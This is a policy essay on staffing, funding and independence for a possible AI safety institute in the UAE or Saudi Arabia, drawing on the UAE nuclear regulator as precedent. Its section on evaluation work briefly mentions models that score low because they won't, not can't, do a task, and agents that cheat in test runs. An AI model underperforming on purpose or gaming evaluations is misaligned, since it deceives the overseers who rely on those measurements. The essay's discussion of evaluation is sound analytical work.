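A contract that gives a Gulf ministry 30 days to examine a new model is of little use if nobody in the country knows how to examine it. A sceptic could agree that the UAE and Saudi Arabia need this testing but doubt that they could staff an institute. Few people can do the work, and the companies that build frontier models also want to hire them.

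How much the shortage of specialists matters depends on how many an institute needs. One that starts with a single risk needs about a dozen. That is few enough to recruit, but losing two or three from so small a team would hurt.

### Who is hard to find

An evaluation engineer builds the test, which for a simulated cyberattack consists of the network, the code that scores each step and the system that records what the model did. The job looks like ordinary software engineering, but a bug that makes one step impossible will make every model seem to get stuck there. A machine-learning researcher works out how to get the model's best performance, how many runs are enough, and whether a low score means that the model couldn't do the task or wouldn't.

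Neither can judge whether an attack would work on a real company, which takes someone who has broken into networks professionally. Chemical and biological tests likewise need scientists who can tell a workable recipe for a weapon from one that only looks workable. The answer key to such a test could help an attacker, so the institute must vet these scientists and store their work securely.

Each of these skills exists in the Gulf, but an institute needs people who can combine them, and a good hacker may never have evaluated a language model. Even the managers need specialist knowledge. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement with an August 2026 deadline, calls for someone who knows frontier AI well enough to discuss research strategy with the technical staff.

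Saudi Arabia's SAMAI programme has taught more than a million people to use AI in their daily lives and jobs, but it doesn't train them to evaluate AI systems. Ahmed Al-Ghamdi, who runs SDAIA's training work, told Arab News that an important part of the programme covered ethics, responsible use and protecting data. An official who knows not to paste citizens' records into a chatbot prevents a leak, and one who understands that agents make mistakes may question a bad recommendation.

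The UAE's equivalent aims to turn more than 80,000 federal employees into "Agentic AI experts", according to a paid promotion on CNN. The programme covers employees at every level, so "expert" must mean something much broader here.

Mass training could still produce more specialists eventually. If one SAMAI trainee in 10,000 specialised in testing models, Saudi Arabia would have 100 evaluators. Those trainees would first need a technical education, several years of practice and an employer willing to teach them.

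### How big the existing institutes are

AISI had more than 100 technical staff in October 2026. Its budget for the 2025/26 financial year was £66 million. Its parent department, DSIT (2025), planned £60 million a year for the next four years, until 2029/30, which was enough to maintain existing operations. October's extra £120 million would raise the four-year total by half, to £360 million, if the government spends it over the same period.

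Even AISI doesn't cover everything. When the government renamed it in 2025, it dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit, according to Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*.

The American centre is much smaller. It has changed its name again, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives $11 million but no headcount for the centre. NIST's AI work as a whole has 93 posts and a base budget of $57 million, so the centre would have about 18 posts if they were spread in proportion to money.

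The submission includes a request to Congress for another $16 million and 34 posts. NIST expects the centre to publish four evaluation reports in 2027 without the increase and eight with it. By 2029 those figures would be five and twelve. That is about five extra posts for each extra report in 2029, although the new staff would also do other work.

These plans look optimistic now. Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration was planning in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. AISI could probably absorb such a loss, but a body of about 18 people could be left without most of its leadership.

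Recent official staff counts for the smaller institutes are hard to find, so their work is a better guide to what a small team can do. The institutes in Singapore and South Korea are part of larger research bodies, so they can presumably share computers, support staff and some researchers. Japan's plan to rely on partners' tests, and the guidance written by Singapore and Canada, suggest that a small team can apply other people's work and develop useful methods. But it would struggle to build a new cyber range every time models could complete the tasks in the old one.

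### A minimal institute

An institute in the UAE or Saudi Arabia could start by measuring what models can do in a cyberattack and testing whether their safeguards and answers are reliable in Arabic. Cyber is the sensible first risk because both governments already employ people who defend networks, and the tests don't require a stock of dangerous biological information. The institute could leave biology until later. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that Britain is spending £165 million on a separate AI biosecurity initiative, including a £100 million laboratory. techUK, a trade association, calls AI biosecurity "a very specific field" and thinks it needs its own technical talent.

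The salaries below are those NIST proposed for its 34 new posts. The choice of roles and the number of people in each are assumptions.

| Role | Posts | Salary each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director with a technical background | 1 | $169,279 | $169,279 |
| Machine-learning researchers | 3 | $169,279 | $507,837 |
| Evaluation engineers | 4 | $143,913 | $575,652 |
| Offensive cyber specialists | 3 | $169,279 | $507,837 |
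| Arabic test designers | 2 | $143,913 | $287,826 |
| Engineers to run and contain the test systems | 2 | $143,913 | $287,826 |
| Programme manager | 1 | $143,913 | $143,913 |
| Administrator | 1 | $77,771 | $77,771 |
| **Total** | **17** | | **$2,557,941** |

NIST budgets another 37% of salary for benefits. Its request also includes about $11 million for everything else, such as research contracts, equipment and outside services. The Gulf institute would have half as many posts, so assume that it needs half as much:

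annual cost = $2.56 million × 1.37 + $5.5 million ≈ $9 million

This estimate may be too low. AISI's planned budget is as much as £600,000 per technical employee, though that also pays for grants and other staff. At that rate, the 15 technical posts in the table would cost £9 million. A Gulf institute might also have to pay more than AISI, whose salaries go up to £145,000, somewhat above the American figures. Doubling every salary, with benefits in proportion, would raise the first estimate to about $12.5 million. Governments building data centres that cost billions could afford any of these sums.

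If this institute published as many reports per staff position as the American institute, it would produce three or four substantial evaluations a year. It would have nobody to test models for chemical or biological weapons risks and would have trouble examining two new models in the same month.

It would also be fragile. If each of the three cyber specialists had a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of losing at least one would be

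1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

A replacement might take months to find and vet, so an institute of this size should expect to recruit almost constantly. It should also make sure at least two people understand each test.

### The pool in the Gulf

Eleven of the 17 posts are hard to fill: the director, the researchers, the evaluation engineers and the cyber specialists. The Arabic test designers should be easier to find, since the teams behind Balsam and Alyah have already written large Arabic tests. Most of the other staff could come from ordinary technology jobs.

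The obvious places to look for the eleven are MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, KAUST (a Saudi research university near Jeddah), and the state-backed developers TII, G42 and Humain. No public count shows how many of their staff have evaluated a model for dangerous capabilities. G42's leaderboard for extreme risks suggests it has some, and TII presumably has engineers who attack its AgentGuard filters.

On general measures of AI talent, the UAE ranks high for growth but low for level. It ranked first globally for growth in the concentration of AI talent, at 121% between 2019 and 2025, according to The Daily Tribune's *UAE tops global ranking in AI talent growth*. That figure comes from Stanford University's AI Index and counts LinkedIn members. *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), a report for the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, cites another Stanford index that placed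 the UAE 26th out of 32 countries for the level of that concentration. A country that starts from a small base can grow quickly and still have a low concentration of talent.

The UAE does better on research. It ranked 14th in 2025 by papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Ray and colleagues conclude that the country's pool of specialists is small but highly skilled and still growing. They had no obvious reason to play down the country's strengths, since Google paid for their report and the UAE embassy funds other work at the same centre.

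For the institute, the small size of the pool matters more than its growth. Suppose, for illustration, that the UAE has 1,000 people who train or study large models, that 5% of them have done serious evaluation work, and that a quarter of those would consider a government job. That leaves 12 or 13 candidates for seven research and engineering posts, and some of them may not be good enough. The UAE could then fill the posts, but it would have few candidates to choose from, and its AI developers would notice the departures. There is even less public evidence about Saudi Arabia's pool, so it could be better or worse off.

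### Hiring from abroad

Both governments could recruit foreigners, as they usually do when they lack specialists. The Baker Institute (2026), a think tank in Houston, lists access to talent among the region's strengths in AI. The region can have this access even if the local pool is small, because a rich country with low taxes can recruit many people who don't yet live there. Ray and colleagues say that UAE salaries compete with Silicon Valley's. Since 2022, the UAE has also let skilled workers sponsor their own residence through a Green Visa, and jobseekers can enter for up to 120 days.

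However, pay alone may not be enough. Kore and Dhawan note that institutes generally can't match the leading AI companies' salaries, so they appeal to researchers' desire for public service and impact. AISI also advertises pre-release access to several frontier models, a direct line to the prime minister's office and the chance to publish. A Gulf institute could match the salary and perhaps the direct line to the country's leadership, but it would start without access to the models. Foreigners are also less likely to see working for the Saudi state as public service.

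The Gulf could also offer specialists access to the UAE's control tower and its records of agents at work, with the right to publish what they find. That might attract better candidates than a larger bonus would. Without the right to publish, the institute would mostly attract people interested in the money.

Keeping foreign recruits is harder than hiring them. Expatriates make up 89% of the UAE's population, and Ray and colleagues warn that continued reliance on them creates long-term risks if retention is low or global demand for AI talent rises. Demand for AI evaluators is already high, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises to admit outside evaluators will increase it. If the eleven specialists stayed for three years on average, the institute would need to replace nearly four of them every year. Foreigners who leave may also take their knowledge to another country, while an Emirati who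 left for G42 would keep it in Abu Dhabi.

Security clearance makes the shortage worse. The UK's AI Security Institute may hire people of any nationality, but its programme manager must pass a security check that normally requires having lived in the UK for the past five years. If Abu Dhabi copied that residence rule, a researcher who moved there in 2027 would not qualify until 2032. A citizens-only rule would exclude nine in ten residents. Under a looser rule, an American developer might refuse to share an unreleased model with some of the institute's staff.

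The institute can limit the problem by keeping most of its work unclassified. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this to some extent. It describes its role as leading unclassified evaluations, even of capabilities that could threaten national security. Foreign staff in the Gulf could build the cyber range, test open-weight models and run the Arabic tests, while a few cleared citizens handled intelligence and restricted models. Those citizens would need enough technical skill to understand the results, so the institute should pair them with experienced foreigners from the start. The UAE's nuclear regulator also relied on foreign experts in its early years.

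This makes reliance on foreigners a manageable risk for the first few years, if the institute uses them to train citizens. If every specialist is still a foreigner on a short contract after five years, the government will have paid for some evaluations but gained little ability to do its own.

### How much of the work software can do

Better tools could also reduce the number of specialists needed. A new institute can use AISI's free Inspect software instead of writing its own. AI coding agents can build parts of a test network, run the same attack on several models and draw the charts. The four evaluation engineers in the example might do the work that eight would have done in 2024.

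Some of the work involves too much text for people to read anyway. A single run of AISI's simulated attack on a company can use 100 million tokens, or roughly 75 million words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take 5,000 hours, nearly three years of full-time work. The actual record is probably far shorter, because much of the total may be text that the model rereads, but nobody is going to read ten such runs from beginning to end. Software has to search them for signs of cheating, errors in the test and unexpected behaviour.

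A person still has to decide whether the software is right. If it flags 50 passages in each run and an expert needs ten minutes to check each one, ten runs would take about 83 hours, or two working weeks, which one specialist could manage. Checking the unflagged passages would take longer, and the expert would have to sample some of them to find out what the software misses.

Reading only the final answer would save that time, but the saving isn't worth missing serious mistakes that only an agent's intermediate steps would reveal. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can do that and still make a serious mistake along the way.

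Automation also helps least at the beginning, when someone has to decide what to test. A program can run the Gulf Arabic benefit claims a thousand times, but only someone who knows the dialect would think to include *ʿyal*. In cyber tests, the designer has to guess which attacks will matter next year. So better tools may let an institute of 17 test more models, but they probably wouldn't let it start with five people.

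### Would an institute take staff from those who need them?

Even a fully staffed institute might not make the country safer. If it hired its evaluators from G42, TII and MBZUAI, people who had been making models safer would be writing reports about them instead.

If G42 had eight people testing its models and the institute hired three of them, G42 would have five left to carry out the evaluations it has promised. Testers inside the company can also get a model changed while its developers are still training it. The institute would usually see the model later and could only ask for changes. If G42 responded by cutting its own tests and relying on the institute's, some faults would take longer to fix.

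On the other hand, an evaluator at the institute can examine models from G42, TII, Humain and OpenAI, and can tell the public what is wrong with them. An evaluator at G42 works mainly on G42's own products, and the company decides what to publish. Moving a tester to the institute probably makes the country safer if the developer has eight of them, but probably not if it loses its only competent one. G42 can also hire a replacement, though from the same small pool.

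The effect should weaken over time. More students will study evaluation if they see jobs in it, and MBZUAI and KAUST would have a reason to teach it. But a doctorate takes several years, so an institute that opened in 2027 would compete with the developers for specialists well before it increased the supply. It should recruit most of its first researchers abroad and limit how many it hires from any one local employer.

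Part-time arrangements would reduce the damage further. Kore and Dhawan report that some institutes have explored joint appointments with universities, sabbaticals for people from industry, and rotating fellowships. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers guest researcher arrangements alongside federal jobs. A professor who spent two days a week at a Gulf institute could keep teaching and give students real evaluation problems to work on. Sabbaticals from developers need more care, because a G42 engineer who expects to return to G42 shouldn't test its models. An institute could also borrow foreign evaluators or share staff with its neighbours, which would take fewer specialists from local employers.

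The competition may be fiercest for cyber specialists. The Straits Times reported that on 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. In such an emergency, a government wants its best hackers to protect its ministries rather than simulate an attack on an imaginary company. The institute could agree in advance to release its three specialists in an emergency, which would delay its reports by a few weeks. The delay would matter little if emergencies stayed rare, but they may well become routine as AI models get better at finding flaws.

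The UAE and Saudi Arabia could test the scarcity objection before founding an institute. Either government could advertise the eleven specialist posts now, state the salaries, clearance rules and right to publish, and ask outside evaluators to judge the applications. If 40 qualified people applied, mostly from abroad, the objection would be much weaker. If only five did, and four of them already tested models for G42, the government would do better to fund university posts first.

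## The objection that the state would be testing its own companies

Suppose the UAE fills all 17 posts, and a year later the institute finds that a new G42 model can help an amateur break into a power company. The institute's director would have to decide whether to publish a finding about a company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser.

The objection is that the institute's findings would lack independence or credibility. A tester has to be able to report bad news, but in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, the leaders who control the main AI developers would also fund the institute and choose its head.

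Those are separate problems. An institute lacks independence if pressure changes what it tests, finds or publishes. It lacks credibility if outsiders don't believe it, and that can happen to an honest institute too. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of models have a serious flaw, and that a tester finds 80% of the flaws and never raises a false alarm. If it is honest, about 5% of the models it passes are still flawed. If it hides half of its bad findings and passes those models anyway, the figure is

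0.2 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (0.2 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) + 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.92 ≈ 13%

A foreign buyer who thinks the tester is equally likely to be honest or to hide everything also arrives at 13%, even if the tester is honest. A Gulf institute could therefore do everything right and still lose much of the value of its work abroad. Publishing a serious failure by a state-owned model would help, because a tester that hid everything would never do that.

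Credibility matters most for the arguments about international standing and American trust. A ministry that wants to know whether its AI benefits agent misreads Gulf Arabic needs an honest answer, but it doesn't need foreigners to believe that answer.

### Who controls the developers

In January 2024, the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, established the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. Less than two months later, the council announced the creation of the investment company MGX, according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Aletihad reports that the council develops and carries out Abu Dhabi's policies on AI research, infrastructure and investment, and that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs it. He also chairs MGX, Abu Dhabi's main AI investor, and G42, its largest AI company.

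Other officials also hold several of these posts. Khaldoon Al Mubarak is vice chairman of MGX, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX second board meeting*. He also runs Mubadala, sits on G42's board and heads the agency that advises the president on strategic policy, according to the Milken Institute's undated biography, *Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak*.

Falcon's developer, TII, has a different chain of command. It reports to the Advanced Technology Research Council under Faisal Al Bannai, the presidential adviser. TII also works on AI safety and evaluation, according to Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond*. Its evaluators would be useful to an institute, but TII would be a poor place to house one because it would be testing its own model.

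At the October event where Al Bannai called for independent testing, the CNN journalist Becky Anderson asked him about a government that is investor, regulator, customer and builder at once. Khaleej Times reports that he acknowledged the tension but saw no point in waiting for a perfect way to govern AI, because "nobody will wait". That is a reasonable argument for building AI before the rules are perfect, but it leaves open who should test the result.

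Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco, has bought 49% of Humain, and the Public Investment Fund has kept 51%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026). Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash this year and transferring AI, computing and digital assets, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *PIF and Aramco Complete HUMAIN Deal to Expand Saudi Arabia's AI Capabilities*. Aramco also plans to use Humain's services across its own operations.

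The state also controls Humain's second large shareholder, the national oil company Aramco, so Aramco's investment did not add an independent owner. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla, suggested two explanations for the deal in EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026). Saudi Arabia may be coordinating its energy, finance and technology institutions to support one AI industry. Or Humain may be struggling to attract private money, in which case the deal only moves risk from one state-controlled institution to another. In either case, a damaging report on ALLaM would now hurt both the sovereign wealth fund and Aramco. It would also embarrass SDAIA, which developed ALLaM and still writes the kingdom's AI rules.

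The conflict is probably harder to avoid in Saudi Arabia. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman oversees both SDAIA and the fund that controls Humain, and almost any other ministry or agency that hosted an institute would answer to him too. The UAE could avoid it a little more easily, because its prime minister is the ruler of Dubai, while the main developers belong to Abu Dhabi. An institute under the federal cabinet would not report to G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, though his federal post and his family's position would still give him influence.

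### Shares in foreign developers

The conflict also arises when testing imported models, because Gulf funds own parts of the companies that make them. MGX holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Humain has invested in xAI, and a Saudi state fund holds shares in Mistral.

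These are large investments. *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's second board meeting of 2026* (Aletihad, 2026) reports that MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, which was MGX's fifth follow-on investment in the company. Anthropic had at first refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that by November, after Anthropic's debut on the Nasdaq stock exchange, MGX had made about $20 billion on its investment in the company. A 1% fall in that gain would be $200 million, around 22 times the yearly cost of the minimal institute described earlier. A report from a small Gulf institute probably wouldn't move Anthropic's share price, but officials might still prefer not to take the risk.

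The shareholdings could also help the institute. A long-term investor would rather hear about a dangerous flaw before it causes a disaster. MGX owns shares in three rival developers, so it has no obvious reason to want a test that favours one of them. Bias would be more likely in comparisons with developers that Gulf funds have no shares in, such as the makers of cheap Chinese models.

Humain's position is more awkward. It invested $3 billion in xAI, and their partnership includes deploying xAI's Grok models in Saudi Arabia, according to Verdict's *HUMAIN takes minority stake in xAI with $3bn investment*. The two companies also plan to develop more than 500 megawatts of computing infrastructure together. If a Saudi institute advised ministries not to use Grok, Humain could lose as both an investor and a partner. The institute should at least list the state's known shareholdings at the top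 of every report, as financial analysts do.

### The parts of independence

It is easy to claim independence in a press release, so it helps to break independence into criteria that an outsider can check. The UAE has already written most of these criteria into law for nuclear power. The table compares the provisions of the UAE government's *Federal Decretal Law No. (6) of 2009* (2009), which created the country's nuclear regulator, with what is public about the UAE testing lab.

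| Part of independence | Nuclear regulator | UAE testing lab |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Its own legal personality, with financial and administrative independence | Under the Cyber Security Council; no law of its own found |
| Appointment and dismissal | The cabinet appoints the board for three-year terms and can remove members on listed grounds; the board appoints the chief executive | No rules found |
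| Budget | Government money, its own revenue, and grants that don't conflict with its aims | No figures found |
| Choice of tests | Inspectors can enter any relevant site at any time | Apparently tests what agencies and developers submit |
| Right to publish | A duty to publish licence decisions with reasons, inspection summaries and penalties, with exceptions | No duty found |
| Outside review | An independent financial audit by law, and international reviews in practice | None found |

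The nuclear law has weak points that an AI institute shouldn't copy. The cabinet can remove a board member for misconduct or for any action that conflicts with the authority's "interests or objectives". A cabinet that disliked a refusal could use that phrase to justify removing board members over it.

The exceptions to publication are broad too. The regulator may withhold information, including a company's trade secrets, when it thinks the public interest requires it. An AI institute would need some secrecy, but the same clause could also let it hide a result only because publishing it would hurt G42's sales. A narrower clause would let the institute withhold the details of a test but require it to name the model, the risk and the outcome.

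The choice of which models to test gets less attention than the decision to publish results, but it may be easier to abuse. A government that controls the list doesn't have to suppress bad results, because it can leave out any model that might embarrass it. An institute could publish 30 honest evaluations of foreign models and look productive while avoiding the hardest part of its job, which is testing models from the state's own companies.

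### The nuclear regulator and the state's reactors

The UAE's nearest precedent for an institute that tests G42 is its nuclear regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR), which oversees the state-owned Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC). ENEC's *President Establishes Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation* (2009) records that Khaldoon Al Mubarak became its first chairman when the president created the company by decree in December 2009. FANR has therefore had to regulate a company chaired by one of Abu Dhabi's most powerful officials, who now sits on the boards of MGX and G42.

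FANR's founding law came three months before the decree that created ENEC, so the regulator had legal authority before the company had a reactor or a workforce. An AI institute can't have that advantage, because the UAE's AI developers are already large and well connected.

The UAE hired a foreigner to run its nuclear regulator, FANR: William Travers, a former executive director of the American nuclear regulator (Zawya, 2009). The cabinet also appointed a board of nine officials, so FANR was still part of the government. But the authorities barred board members and their families from ties to any part of the nuclear business (The National, *New law sets UAE's nuclear age in motion*).

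Two years later, the UAE invited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes nuclear safety, to review FANR. The team, which included 13 senior regulators from 12 countries, interviewed staff at both FANR and ENEC and asked whether FANR would put safety first if that delayed the programme. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011) rated FANR's effective independence as "high and satisfactory", partly because its chairman reported each year to the minister of presidential affairs, who wasn't responsible for energy policy.

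But the reviewers couldn't find any way for a company or member of the public to appeal FANR's decisions to a court or another outside body. The IAEA (2015) reported that when its team returned that year, FANR had dealt with 43 of the 48 findings, but the government still hadn't completed its system of fines.

In 2011, though, FANR hadn't yet had to stop anything important. Barakah 1, the country's first reactor, was a better test. It was due to start in 2017, but that May ENEC postponed commercial operation until 2018. The reactor had no operating licence, and ENEC said it wanted more time for international assessments and staff training, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

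Accounts of the next delay differ. Nuclear Engineering International's *Further delays for startup of UAE nuclear plant* reports that FANR deferred operation until 2019 because of concerns about the staff's expertise. World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 start-up schedule revised for operator training* reports that the operator, ENEC's subsidiary Nawah, attributed the new date to its own review of how long its staff needed to get ready and obtain approvals. Both could be true, since a company that expects its regulator to refuse approval has good reason to announce the delay first.

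In March 2019, a year after construction of the reactor finished, FANR's director general, Christer Viktorsson, said, "We are not yet ready to issue the operating licence" (World Nuclear News, *FANR in final stages of Barakah licensing process*). FANR issued the licence in February 2020, almost five years after the application. By then it had carried out more than 185 inspections and asked for about 2,000 further pieces of information (World Nuclear News, *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*).

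A finished reactor stood idle for nearly two years before FANR approved it. FANR doesn't appear to have refused ENEC a licence outright, and it is hard to know how much of the delay it caused. Still, this is fairly strong evidence that an Emirati body can hold up a prestigious state project, at least when it is backed by law and foreign experts are watching.

Those experts also criticised the operator in public. The IAEA's *Report of the INIR Phase 3 Mission to the UAE* (2018) said that Nawah still had to finish its operating procedures and finish training and certifying key staff before it loaded fuel. By September of that year, the UAE had received ten major review missions, according to its ambassador to the IAEA. After the reactor started, specialists from Finland, Hungary and the UK returned to check on safety improvements, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA finds operational safety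 enhanced at UAE plant*.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. FANR, the UAE's nuclear regulator, could base its rules on the IAEA's published safety standards and ask the IAEA to send people who had regulated reactors for decades. The UAE still writes national reports on nuclear safety and responds to recommendations from international review meetings, according to Aletihad. The International Network has no known system for judging whether a member is independent.

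A Gulf institute could ask another country's institute to review it. A review can be useful even when the country under review asked for it, as the UAE did with its IAEA nuclear reviews. But a country that suddenly stopped inviting the IAEA would alarm its neighbours and the foreign companies that supply its reactors, while hardly anyone might notice if it stopped inviting a foreign AI institute.

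FANR could also withhold a licence, a power that AI safety institutes usually lack. TII might release a Falcon model even after an institute had published an alarming report on it. FANR could also take nearly five years to assess a plant, because the plant's licence may allow it to run for up to 60. But a developer may replace a model within months, so an institute that worked at FANR's pace would publish its findings after the model had gone out of use.

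State ownership would also be a bigger problem for an AI safety institute than for a nuclear regulator, because the owner would have less reason to listen. If a reactor at Barakah melted down, the UAE would suffer first and most, so its leaders had a selfish reason to listen to FANR. A dangerous open-weight model could do most of its harm in other countries, and its owner could reasonably hope that nobody would trace that harm back to Abu Dhabi.

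The risk from AI agents in the UAE's own ministries is closer to the nuclear case, because the government would have to deal with residents angered by the agents' mistakes. An institute might therefore find it easier to report a faulty AI agent that handles visas than a Falcon model that helps criminals abroad.

### What Singapore's example adds

Singapore has a similar potential conflict of interest. Its government funds both SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asia, and a safety institute at Nanyang Technological University. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round, in which MGX also invested (Combs, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding*). Singapore still joined the International Network, and its institute now helps write guidance for the other members.

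This shows that other governments will work with a tester whose state also pays for a model. It is weaker evidence that such a tester will publish unfavorable results, because SEA-LION is mostly a public research project. A poor result might embarrass its builders, but it wouldn't threaten an investment of billions or a company whose chairman helps run the country's security policy.

Singapore has also let outsiders test its own model, SEA-LION. In late 2024 its media and technology regulator had people from several Asian countries try to get biased answers out of SEA-LION and models from Anthropic, Cohere and Meta. A Gulf institute could run Falcon, ALLaM and three foreign models through the same Arabic tests, with outsiders writing some of the questions, so that it would be difficult to blame the test if Falcon did worst.

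Housing the institute at a university might also make it somewhat more independent of the ministries. MBZUAI is the obvious candidate in Abu Dhabi, but the state funds it and it trains its own models, so it would have a smaller version of TII's problem.

### Testing models for their politics

Another worry is that the institute would do what its government wanted. Officials could define a model as "unsafe" if it criticises the ruling family or discusses political prisoners. The institute would then measure how reliably models avoid these subjects, and foreign developers might train their models to pass its tests.

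UAE law already gives developers a reason to make their models cautious about politics. The country's 2021 cybercrime law punishes people who spread rumours and false news online, and *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) lists it among the existing Gulf laws with provisions that bear on AI. The law could lead to censored models, but it isn't evidence of how Falcon or ALLaM behaves, and good public measurements of that are hard to find. A researcher could measure it by asking each model equivalent questions about the Emirati, Saudi, British and Chinese governments, in Arabic and English, and comparing the refusals.

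The Saudi-Alignment Benchmark mixes facts and norms, which shows how accuracy and conformity can get confused. A government's AI assistant should know local customs. But if an institute combined accuracy and conformity in one safety score, a model could lose marks for a political opinion just as it would for getting a visa rule wrong.

Albous and colleagues compared the AI strategies and related policies of all six GCC states from 2018 to 2024. They found that governments relied more on strategies and ethical principles than on binding rules, an approach they call "soft regulation". This lets governments move quickly, but the researchers warned that it could lead to "ethicswashing", in which a government makes grand ethical declarations without enforcing them. All six strategies mentioned privacy. Those of the UAE, Kuwait and Oman also mentioned robustness and safety, but those of Saudi Arabia,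 Bahrain and Qatar did not.

One of the three researchers works at MBRSG, which later proposed the UAE institute, so the warning comes partly from inside the system. But it is a warning about a risk, and the findings can't show that any Gulf government has used ethical language as a cover. Albous and colleagues studied documents up to January 2025, and they acknowledged that documents may not reflect what officials do in practice.

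But soft regulation would make it easier to misuse an institute for political ends. If no law defines an unsafe model, whoever controls the institute can change its definition without telling anyone. The researchers also found that charities and other civil society groups had little role in Gulf AI policy, which leaves fewer people to object.

Testing a model's answers on political topics can be legitimate. In 2025, the American centre CAISI measured how often models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek repeated misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. The same kind of test could be used to catch censorship or to enforce it, depending on which answers count as a pass. A Gulf institute's founding law could limit its testing to dangerous capabilities, security and reliability, and require it to publish its test categories and scoring rules. Outsiders could then at least see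 if the institute was testing for something like "insulting state institutions".

A government that wants to censor AI can already do so through its media laws or its control of the developers. An institute would mainly make the censorship look more respectable. Foreign institutes therefore have good reason to read the new institute's founding law before they agree to work with it. The risk of censorship is still a weak reason for the UAE or Saudi Arabia to do no testing at all.

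### Do Western testers have the same problem?

Supporters of a Gulf institute can reply that nobody in this field is free of conflicts of interest. Private developers test their own models and then sell them. The UK institute depends on those developers for access to their models and belongs to a government department that also wants the AI industry to grow. The American centre is meant to advocate for American interests, and it has already lost a director because of White House politics.

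By the table's measures, these bodies don't look especially independent. The UK institute has less formal separation from ministers than FANR. So a conflict of interest can't be enough to rule out an institute, because it would also rule out the British and American ones.

The Gulf's conflict of interest is still greater than theirs, however. When the UK institute reports that an American model can complete a cyberattack, no British minister chairs the company that made it. More importantly, outsiders in these countries can often find out what officials would rather not tell them. Australia's parliament obtained officials' messages about the Medicare breach, and reporters revealed the American centre's troubles as they happened. A Gulf institute would have fewer outsiders scrutinising it, so it would need stronger written protections than the UK institute has.

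The one advantage of state ownership is access. Western institutes have to ask developers for it, but Abu Dhabi's leaders could order TII and G42 to hand over their unreleased models, training records and internal test results, and Riyadh could do the same with Humain. A Gulf institute might therefore know more about its domestic models than any Western institute knows about OpenAI's. It would find flaws more easily, but state ownership would also make it harder to disclose them.

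The objection is weak when the institute tests whether an AI visa agent leaks passport numbers, because the government that owns the agent wants to know. It is much stronger when the institute certifies to foreign buyers that Falcon is safe. A foreign institute, or a shared Gulf one that no single owner controlled, would then have to repeat the tests.

Before testing a state-owned model, the institute could also announce the date, the tests and the score that would count as a failure, and promise to publish the result within 60 days. If it published nothing by then, outsiders would have good reason to suspect that the model had failed.

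## One institute for the whole GCC

The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) is a bloc of six monarchies, founded in 1981 and based in Riyadh. Its members are Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. According to the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, the GCC has brought them a customs union, intelligence sharing and freedom of movement for their citizens, but plans for a single currency and a common foreign policy have stalled or fallen short.

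An AI safety institute shared by all six GCC states would need fewer specialists than several national ones, and it would not answer only to the government that owned the model being tested. But the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which have spent much of the past year quarrelling, would have to agree on where to put it, who should run it and what it could publish about their companies.

### Three ways to share the work

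The most ambitious design is a single institute with its own staff. A looser one links national teams through a small secretariat. In the loosest, the six states agree on a testing standard and accept results from each other's labs, without a joint body.

| | Single institute | Network of national teams | Shared standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | All six states, through a common budget | Each state pays its own team and a share of the secretariat | Each state pays its own lab, or developers pay a fee |
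| Who tests | The institute's staff | National teams, sometimes together | Any lab the six states have approved |
| Who sees the findings | The institute and its board, then perhaps the public | The home team, which decides what to share | The lab and the developer; other states see the certificate |
| If a member's own model fails | The board decides whether to publish, unless a rule already requires it | The home team may keep quiet; another team can repeat the test if it can get the model | The model gets no certificate, and its developer may try another lab |

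In the loosest design, GCC members would recognise one another's AI tests, much as they already recognise one another's driving licences. Oman can trust a driving test that someone passed in Kuwait, and an Omani ministry could likewise buy an AI agent that the UAE testing lab had certified.

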